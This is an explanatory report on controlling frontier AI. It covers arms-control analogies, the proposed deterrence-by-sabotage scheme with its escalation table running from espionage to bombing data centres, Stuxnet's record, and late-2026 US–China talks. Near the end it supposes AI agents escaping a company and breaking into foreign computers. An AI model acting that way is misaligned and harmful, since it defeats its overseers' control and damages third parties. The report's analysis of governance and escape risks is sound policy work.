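The reductions happened because the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted smaller arsenals, not because of the inspections. Inspections let each side cut its arsenal without having to take the other's word that it was doing the same. They were also easily halted. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

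AI chips are like missiles in that inspectors can count them and few factories can make them. But a chip, unlike a missile, can switch within hours from serving customers to training a banned model, so inspectors have to know what it is computing as well as where it is. A model's weights are even harder to track, because someone can copy them and leave the original in place.

Small violations also matter more with AI. A state that hid 60 warheads on top of a permitted 6,000 would have 1% more than its rival and hardly any advantage. But by Chan and colleagues' estimate, 1% of OpenAI's output would sustain about 200,000 automated researchers. The parties to an AI treaty would have to detect smaller violations than the parties to START did, and they would have less time to respond.

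The Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties, yet India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built them. The world has survived those failures so far. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built despite a ban could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Someone who thinks superintelligence is less dangerous, or further off, could accept a treaty with as many gaps as the nuclear one.

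### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They propose that states instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to gain a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

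A state that races towards superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI, and can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. A state that expects this has less reason to start, because it can no longer count on the 4 points for continuing while the other side halts.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and very hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The researchers describe five levels of action against a rival's project.

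| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages or spying on its staff's devices |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or disabling a data centre's power supply |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or the power plant that serves it |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

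The threat works only if each side knows that the other is ready to carry it out and what would provoke it. Both sides also have to remain vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres for the same reason. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and preventing terrorists and reckless governments from acquiring large numbers of chips.

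Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states will eventually agree on verification and joint off-switches. A state that fears sabotage already has a reason to let inspectors in and show that its data centres are harmless. Such an agreement would bring deterrence closer to the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Whether the threat would work

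A rival needs to know when to act, but research becomes automated gradually. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research with no obvious point at which another government should have objected. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out what would lead to each level of action, and to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all of the research. Full automation is a clearer limit than most, but a rival that waited for it might act too late, and states could dispute any earlier limit.

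States also have to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that AI inspectors might one day examine a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules. But the weaknesses that let spies into a company could also let thieves take its model weights. If the company improved its security, rivals might suspect it was hiding something. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some of this risk. They want companies to be able to keep out terrorists, but consider it unrealistic to keep out the most capable states.

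States may also have too little time to respond. Scher and colleagues worry that a state that kept its chips could leave the treaty they propose and build superintelligence before others reacted. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend preparing cyberattacks in advance and using them well before a project is finished. Preparation would save time, but attacking early means acting on weaker evidence.

An attack based on a mistaken suspicion could start a war. Training runs often go wrong without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives a saboteur cover. It also means that a government could blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues think that agreed levels of escalation, remote data centres and better cyberattacks would keep the risk down, and that bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that a national race to superintelligence would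 provoke the same attacks without any shared understanding of the limits. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that sabotage is safer than a treaty with inspections.

Barnett worries about the opposite, that leaders might be unwilling to use force and so deter nobody. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably use it.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best evidence of what covert sabotage can do. The United States and Israel reportedly created it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the worm. Yet the plant produced more enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009. Some American officials estimated that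 the worm delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but many outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Even a few months' delay could be very useful during an intelligence explosion, but Stuxnet took years to prepare and worked only against particular equipment. Iran also had to replace the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed, whereas an AI developer could restore deleted code from a backup within hours. Spoiling a long training run or destroying the chips would do more damage.

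Stuxnet did not start a war, but it may have provoked retaliation. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks, beginning in late 2011, on dozens of US financial companies. The worm also spread beyond its target and infected about 100,000 computers. Sabotage can probably cause some delay, but Stuxnet gives little reason to think it could hold back a determined state for many years.

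### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

No government had adopted any of these plans by late 2026, but many had begun to ask for international controls. On 21 September, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission had signed it, along with leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

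The signatories wanted companies to have their models tested before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. They did not ask for a halt or a limit on automated research.

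As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The signatories therefore have little direct authority over the leading developers. They have some influence over the supply of chips, because ASML is Dutch and gets the optics for its chip-printing machines from Germany. But withholding those machines would take several years to slow the growth of computing power.

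The United Nations General Assembly opened the same week. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international governance of it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, wanted every country to go further and halt recursive self-improvement.

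The American government was more willing to talk in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. President Xi then visited Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments announced that they would hold more talks in November and set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred term for AI.

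Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Both subjects are relevant to self-improvement, but the talks do not commit either country to limit its research or admit inspectors.

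The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade China's government that the attack was an accident. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
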